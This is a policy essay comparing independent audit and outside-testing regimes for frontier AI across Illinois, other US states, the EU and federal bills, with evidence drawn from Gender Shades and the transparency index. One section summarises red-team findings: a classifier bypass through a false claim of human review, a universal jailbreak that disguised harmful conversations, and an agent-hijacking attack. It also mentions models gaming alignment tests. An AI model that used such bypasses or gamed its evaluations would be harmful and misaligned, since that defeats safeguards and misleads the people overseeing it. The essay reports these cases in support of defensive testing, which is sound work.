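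Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It doesn't have to send them the full report, but must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use and five years after that. They might still obtain the full report in an investigation, since the act exempts any unredacted copy in their possession from public-records requests.

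The Illinois General Assembly set maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to a company that skips the audit, withholds a required document, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and is about the minimum that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost. A company that cared only about money might therefore skip its first audit, though probably not its second. The act does not penalize auditors for careless work.

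### How a dangerous model could pass

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks whether the company complied with the act's framework requirements. This is a governance audit, and its result doesn't establish that any model is safe. The article's opening description of "safety audits of frontier AI models" could therefore mislead a hurried reader.

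Suppose Larkfield's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can break into a well-defended test network in at least nine of ten attempts. Larkfield's new model succeeds in six of ten. The safety committee reviews the result on time, and Larkfield publishes an accurate summary and starts selling the model without the extra safeguards. The auditor finds that Larkfield has complied with its framework and the act.

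An independent evaluator would probably object to the release. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%

A patient attacker would almost certainly get in. Larkfield passes the audit because it followed its own rule, and the rule is bad.

The act gives auditors some grounds to criticise a weak rule. A framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and agreed industry best practice, so an auditor could object if Larkfield ignored a recognised threshold for hacking. But few such thresholds exist, and the act doesn't set any.

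In a September 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the US Senate to fill this gap with compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government. With both in place, Larkfield couldn't choose the threshold its auditor applied.

### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

Illinois's SB 315 closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template and the audit as one of Illinois's main additions.

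| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside evaluators | Company discloses how far they were involved | Company discloses how far they were involved | Company discloses how far they were involved |
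| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A developer can satisfy the rule on outside evaluators by disclosing that it used none. California and New York can punish false statements, but only if someone discovers them, and state officials can't tell from a published framework whether the company follows it. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it.

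The Illinois audit may still help the other states. Companies will probably use much the same framework everywhere, and California also penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. If an auditor hired under Illinois law publishes evidence of a breach, California's attorney general could use it.

### Outside evaluators in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose *systemic risk*. It presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk, a threshold one-tenth of the American states'. Developers have to evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act doesn't require them to hire an auditor.

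The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets the law by other means.

Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test each model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The code allows two exceptions:

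- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process.
- The company looked for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any who were qualified.

A company that relies on the second exception has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify the lack of outside evaluators in its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

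Both exceptions are reasonable, because testing every minor variant would waste scarce experts' time and a shortage of evaluators shouldn't block every release. But the company is the first to judge whether each exception applies. Larkfield could offer evaluators a week of access and no right to publish, receive no good applications, and report that it had searched, so the AI Office would need to ask what terms it had offered.

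The European code calls for outside testing of the model but does not require an annual audit of the company's governance, whereas SB 315 in Illinois requires an outside governance audit but not outside testing of the model.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself. It can do this to judge compliance when a company's documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software connection or other technical means. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

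No private evaluator has authority comparable to the Commission's. But the Commission doesn't have to test any particular model, so regular checks aren't guaranteed. To carry them out, it will also need staff or contractors who can keep up with the developers.

### The federal bills

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ over who would do the checking. None would override stronger state laws.

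| Bill | Who checks | What depends on the result |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

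The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes Maloy, the only Republican of the three, as saying the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work". Jacobs said that no industry should police itself.

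Under the draft, government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. This would address Apollo Research's complaint that outsiders usually arrive only when a model is finished. The evaluators also wouldn't depend on the companies for fees or access. They would have a standard to apply, so they could judge whether a model is safe enough, which an Illinois auditor doesn't have to do. The government could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and embedded evaluators would be well placed to check whether they did.

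The bill's biggest drawback is the delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, six months after the Illinois audits.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the original bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

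Supporters of private verifiers argue that government rules go out of date too quickly. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal that relies on private assessors, points out that the assessors would have to build an industry from scratch to serve about five frontier developers. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent.

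The institute's objection is strong, because five clients can't support much competition. A private market makes more sense if the same firms also audit the many companies that build products on frontier models. Freedman's point about speed applies to government evaluators too, unless Congress lets the regulator update its tests without a new law.

Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal regime that the state has designated as equivalent. Morrison Foerster notes that, unlike California and New York, Illinois will accept a federal regime only if it includes independent audits.

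Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, a year before Illinois requires it. That is too soon for anyone to set up an accreditation scheme, so developers will have to choose among existing firms and non-profits.

### Objections to compulsory audits

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is no agreed standard yet for auditing frontier models. Two competent auditors could examine the same company and disagree about whether it had "substantially complied". This is a serious objection to an audit that claims to measure safety, but less so to a compliance audit, because an auditor can establish whether a committee met or a test took place without a theory of AI risk. General standards for assurance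 work already cover planning, evidence and documentation. The hardest part will be deciding how many breaches a company can have and still substantially comply.

Auditors are in short supply, but few companies need them. If five developers each required a team of ten for three months, each year's audits would take 12.5 person-years of work. The field could supply that, though the same people are in demand as embedded evaluators and government testers, and some would have conflicts of interest. Illinois gave the field 18 months to prepare between the signing of the act and the start of the audits.

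Cost is a weaker objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit would cost the smallest company covered by the duty at most 0.12% of its revenue. Staff time and secure facilities would add to this. A rule covering every start-up would be much harder to defend.

Ritual compliance, in which a company satisfies the auditor without becoming any safer, is the hardest problem to solve. SB 315 may even encourage it, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to make the framework vague. They might replace "The committee will review all test results before every release," which is easy to break and easy to audit, with "The company will consider relevant information as appropriate," which is hard to break but also hard to audit.

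A company that weakens its framework has to publish the change and a justification, which provides some protection because critics can compare the old wording with the new. Auditors could also report which promises were too vague to test. A legislature could go further and make every framework state a few facts, such as who can stop a release and which test results would require them to.

### Audits of large online platforms

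The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. Their duties under the act range from giving users a way to report illegal content to reducing risks to elections and children. The first audit reports came out in late 2024.

Large accounting firms did many of the audits. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a specialist firm. The platforms chose their own auditors, as frontier developers will in Illinois, but under stricter independence rules. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before it, must promise not to sell any in the year after, and can't audit the same platform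 for more than ten years in a row.

The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and then gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single failed duty can be enough for a negative opinion, so readers can learn little from it about how serious the failings are. The conclusions on individual duties are much more useful because they show, for example, whether a platform failed to keep a proper archive of advertisements or failed to protect children.

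Critics say the first audits were too procedural. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a button for reporting illegal content, but the act also requires platforms to reduce systemic risks with "effective" measures, and there was no accepted way to measure effectiveness. Auditors often relied on definitions and benchmarks that the platforms had supplied, so results might not be comparable across platforms. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left readers without an independent view where they most wanted one.

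Auditors of frontier models will face the same difficulty. Judging whether safeguards against a model escaping control are adequate is about as hard as judging whether measures against harm to elections are "effective", and in both cases the company being audited will have the most detailed definition of the term.

Defenders reply that the audits made platforms document their controls and gave the public the first itemised lists of their failings. They expect the benchmarks to improve as auditors, platforms and regulators learn from each round. This is plausible, since financial auditing also took decades to develop. But it is hard to show that the audits have made platforms safer, because the Commission was investigating several of the same companies at the same time. For example, it fined X €120 million in December 2025, but the audits didn't prompt that case, because the Commission had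 published its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports became public.

The Digital Services Act has two features that would improve SB 315 without adding much burden. Platforms can remove confidential details from the published report, but they have to send the complete version to the regulators. Unless the auditor's opinion is positive, the platform must also respond within a month, either setting out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or explaining why it won't and what it will do instead. Illinois requires auditors to make recommendations when they find material deviations, but it doesn't require the company to respond to them.

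## What outside checks have made public, and what companies changed

Different people see different versions of an audit's findings, which limits who can act on them. Brundage and colleagues want a company's executives and board, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full report, and everyone else to receive a summary or a redacted copy.

The effect of a report depends on who reads it. Engineers who see a draft can fix a fault before release, and a board can delay the launch. A regulator can fine the company if the law allows it. Customers can buy elsewhere and journalists can embarrass the company, but both can act only on what the public version contains.

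Insurers could add to the pressure, because an insurer that would have to pay for an accident has reason to read the audit and can charge more if the results are bad. Some want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide this quickly and to buy only from frontier companies that have explicit cover for AI risks. Governments could also require audits of the AI they buy, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence.

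### What a public report should contain

If Larkfield announced only that it had "passed an independent safety audit", readers would learn almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard structure that covers an audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Readers also need to know what the auditors could see, how they worked, who paid, what the company removed and when to stop relying on the result. For Larkfield's hiring tool, the essentials would fit on one page:

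| Item | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Scope | Version 4.2 of the hiring tool, used for warehouse jobs. The audit did not cover office jobs or the general-purpose model. |
| Access | Inputs, outputs and six months of logs. Larkfield refused access to the training data. |
| Method | 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in first name. The appendix contains the CVs and the scoring rules. |
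| Funding | Larkfield paid $80,000, whatever the result. The auditor does no other work for Larkfield. |
| Redactions | Larkfield removed two passages about its filters. Neither affects the conclusion. |
| Conclusion | The tool ranks women below equally qualified men, which breaks Larkfield's own policy. |
| Confidence | High for CVs like those in the test, low for other kinds. |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or the day Larkfield changes the model, if that is earlier. |

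With this much detail, readers can disagree with the auditor. They could rerun the test with different CVs, or ask why Larkfield wouldn't share its training data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined 13 developers and found that only five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Twelve published test results on what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the model's training data.

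### The re-test of face-analysis systems

Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known evidence that a public audit can change AI products. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The photographs showed members of parliament, with fairly even numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

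The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017, with the companies' names left out. They published the names about seven weeks later.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
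|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Amazon's program still misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women 31% of the time but made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

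The design can't show how much of the large improvement in this table came from naming companies, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. If Amazon's gap had been 50 points then, it would have shrunk by almost 19 points without Gender Shades naming the company, more than IBM's did. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two companies at random. They picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, so it was under some of the same pressure as the named companies. The researchers in Gujarat avoided these problems by assigning factories to the new audit scheme at random.

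Other evidence makes it likely that the audit caused much of the change. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Errors fell by 18 to 30 percentage points for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men, though their error rates were already low. But notifying the companies privately may have mattered as much as publicity. IBM had updated results ready when the researchers presented their study, so it had probably started work before they named it publicly.

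The companies' fixes were also narrower than they seemed. IBM reported that its new version misidentified the gender of only 3.5% of darker-skinned women, but it had counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17%. Guessing gender is also a different task from checking whether two photographs show the same person. A US government agency tested 189 programs on that second task in 2019 and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

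### What the transparency index can take credit for

Gender Shades tested products, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores what developers disclose. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, such as whether a company reveals the size of its training data or has a published policy on protecting whistleblowers. Two researchers score each company independently, then settle their disagreements. The company then sees its draft score and can dispute it or disclose more.

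| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' searches | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports | Same 100 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by 7 companies; researchers' searches for the other 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 reworked, 55 new |

The 2024 edition, by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, is the better evidence that the index made companies disclose more. The questions were the same as in 2023, and companies gave new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. They did so in reports the researchers had requested, so the request was a direct cause, though some companies might have published the same facts later anyway. Some of the new information took little effort to provide, such as a statement that a company hadn't used human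 labour to create training data.

The average then fell by 17 points in 2025, and much of the fall came from a change in the list of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new to the index and averaged only 21.5. The nine companies that the researchers scored in both years fell by five or six points on average, and the researchers had made many of the questions harder.

That small average combines large changes in both directions. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, by 16. Meta fell by 29 and the French developer Mistral by 37. Mistral had stopped writing its own report, which probably lowered its score. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for those that left the work to the researchers. But secretive companies may be less willing to write a report, so the whole difference can't be attributed to who wrote it.

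The clearest evidence of backsliding is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft as its provider of computing power. Neither disclosed the same information about its newer model in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

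Even in 2025, companies' average score rose by 9.7 points after they saw their drafts. Some of this rise came from new disclosure and some from companies pointing out things the researchers had missed, so new disclosure accounts for an average of 9.7 points at most.

None of this shows that companies changed how they build or test models. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some companies to describe how they protect their models from theft, and eight of the 13 now do, but a company can describe its protections without improving them. IBM, which scored 95, wrote almost every answer in the format of the researchers' examples. This made its answers easy to compare, but it also shows that a company can tailor its answers to the index.

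The 2025 scores fit the idea that customers can push companies to disclose more. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about them. But four companies are too few to prove this, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

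The index's publishers follow some of the advice they give. They disclose that their Stanford centre has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer, and that one of the index's lead researchers joined Google after the team finalised the scores.

### Faults that developers fixed after government tests

Government testers can get faults fixed without publicity, because they report directly to the developer's engineers. In 2024 the American and British institutes gave OpenAI their findings on its o1 model before the company released it, according to NIST, the US standards agency. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic described what they had changed after similar tests.

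Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is about the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content. Both institutes tested versions of them before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and continued testing afterwards. They found that a user could get past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the request. Anthropic patched this flaw. The testers also found a *universal jailbreak* (a method that defeats a model's safeguards on many requests) that disguised harmful conversations. Anthropic redesigned its system of safeguards to resist this and similar attacks.

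AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, before the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, let them read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, and switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. The testers attacked the safeguards repeatedly, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that AISI gave the company more than a dozen detailed descriptions of weaknesses. Some led to engineering fixes and others to further training of the classifiers. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger.

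After OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, the American institute found two flaws in it. OpenAI's other protections seemed to make the flaws harmless until the testers combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

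Even without a comparison group, these cases are good evidence that outside testing led to fixes, because the testers reported specific flaws and the companies then fixed them. It's less clear what would have happened without the testers, since OpenAI's own staff or an ethical hacker might have found the same flaw a month later. The companies also chose which cases to describe, and a company is unlikely to volunteer one in which it ignored a warning. UK AISI welcomed both accounts when they came out. Neither company fully lists which fixes it made before release and which after.

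A count of fixed faults also doesn't tell readers how many remain. If two teams test the same system without comparing notes, the overlap between their findings gives a rough answer. Suppose one team finds 12 faults in Larkfield's filters, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults there are, which makes the total

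12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams found 16 different faults between them, so an estimated four remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the same easy ones. Companies that use several testers could publish this estimate without revealing any of the faults.

The Decoder reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking when it tested the model in 2026.

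This testing depends on the companies' cooperation. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that neither company would let AISI test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. If OpenAI did refuse, it seems to have relented, because AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra came from tests with the safeguards off, which an outsider could hardly run without OpenAI's help. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but still hadn't published it in September. Without it, the public can't tell how demanding a model's testing under the framework was.

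### Can an expert's verdict replace published evidence?

Much safety information is secret or hard for non-experts to interpret. Brundage and colleagues therefore want AI companies to do as other industries do and let independent auditors see confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is premature, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that auditors have little to verify. Companies rarely make claims about this risk that are precise enough to be true or false, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model might do well on alignment tests only because its training taught it to game them. She thinks the field most needs far more evidence, which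 outside investigators should gather and publish as scientists do. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to rely on their judgement.

She expects three benefits from publication. AI companies could copy each other's safety methods, which are legally and socially difficult to share in private. Scientists outside the companies, who gain much less than company staff from moving fast, could help set safety standards. Everyone could see which evaluators do good work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one.

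Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. The Hugging Face investigators described their methods in an appendix but didn't release their prompts or code.

The two positions suit different claims. A one-line verdict is enough on whether Larkfield's safety committee met before a launch, because two competent auditors who read the same minutes will agree. But experts who study the same evidence about whether a model would resist human control may reach opposite conclusions, so a bare verdict on that question mostly reflects which expert the company let in. METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic addressed one of these harder questions.

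Financial auditors' verdicts are also more than personal opinions, because accounting rules limit what auditors can conclude and inspectors check their work. Until AI auditors have similar rules and inspections, Cotra's argument is stronger for the most important claims about frontier models.

Companies probably keep more secret than they need to, though Brundage and colleagues are right that some evidence has to stay secret, such as a working jailbreak or a training method that would speed up rivals. Google told Wan and colleagues that revealing how much computing power it used for training could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. IBM published its figure and said its model cost about $10 million. This doesn't refute Google, because IBM's model is small and has fewer secrets worth stealing. But both Google and Anthropic disclosed enough about how they prevent theft of their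 models to earn a point on the index, and Wan and colleagues think that disclosing this much detail reduces security little, if at all.

When evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator with the same access could publish a separate conclusion, so readers would at least learn whether the two evaluators disagreed.

### When a sound audit reassures too much

Even an accurate audit can do harm if people think it proves more than it does. Suppose that 20% of companies have a serious hidden problem, and that a basic audit catches 30% of those and never raises a false alarm. Of the companies that pass, the share with a hidden problem is

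(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

A pass lowers the risk only from 20% to 15%. If customers take it as proof of safety and use the product 50% more, expected harm goes up, because 1.5 × 15% is more than 20%. An audit that catches 90% of problems would cut the risk to about 2.4%, so customers could use the product much more and still be safer than before.

Companies can make this worse by publishing only the good results. Imagine that Larkfield's model has a serious fault and that each of five auditors has an independent 90% chance of finding it. The chance that at least one of them misses it is

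1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If Larkfield quietly hires all five auditors and publishes only a clean report, the public sees one careful auditor with a good record and doesn't learn about the other four. Drug trials had the same problem, and many countries now require researchers to register them in advance. A public register that listed each AI audit when it began would let readers ask what happened to the missing reports.

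People can also stretch a narrow result to cover something the auditors never tested. The re-test behind Microsoft's success in 2018 measured only how well its program guessed gender, which is little evidence of whether it would match an innocent person to a suspect's photograph. A police force that read about the result might still have concluded that Microsoft's face recognition was now fair. Rankings can mislead people in a similar way, since Anthropic can truthfully say that it came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index even though its grade was a C+.

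A missing audit is just as easy to misread, because a New York employer that posts none may not use a hiring tool.

Certification firms don't let a company with a certified management system put the certifier's mark on its products, because buyers would think someone had tested the products. AI evaluators could write a similar rule into their contracts, along with the right to correct the company in public. If Larkfield advertised its general-purpose model as "independently audited" based on a report about its hiring tool, the auditor could say publicly that nobody had examined the model.
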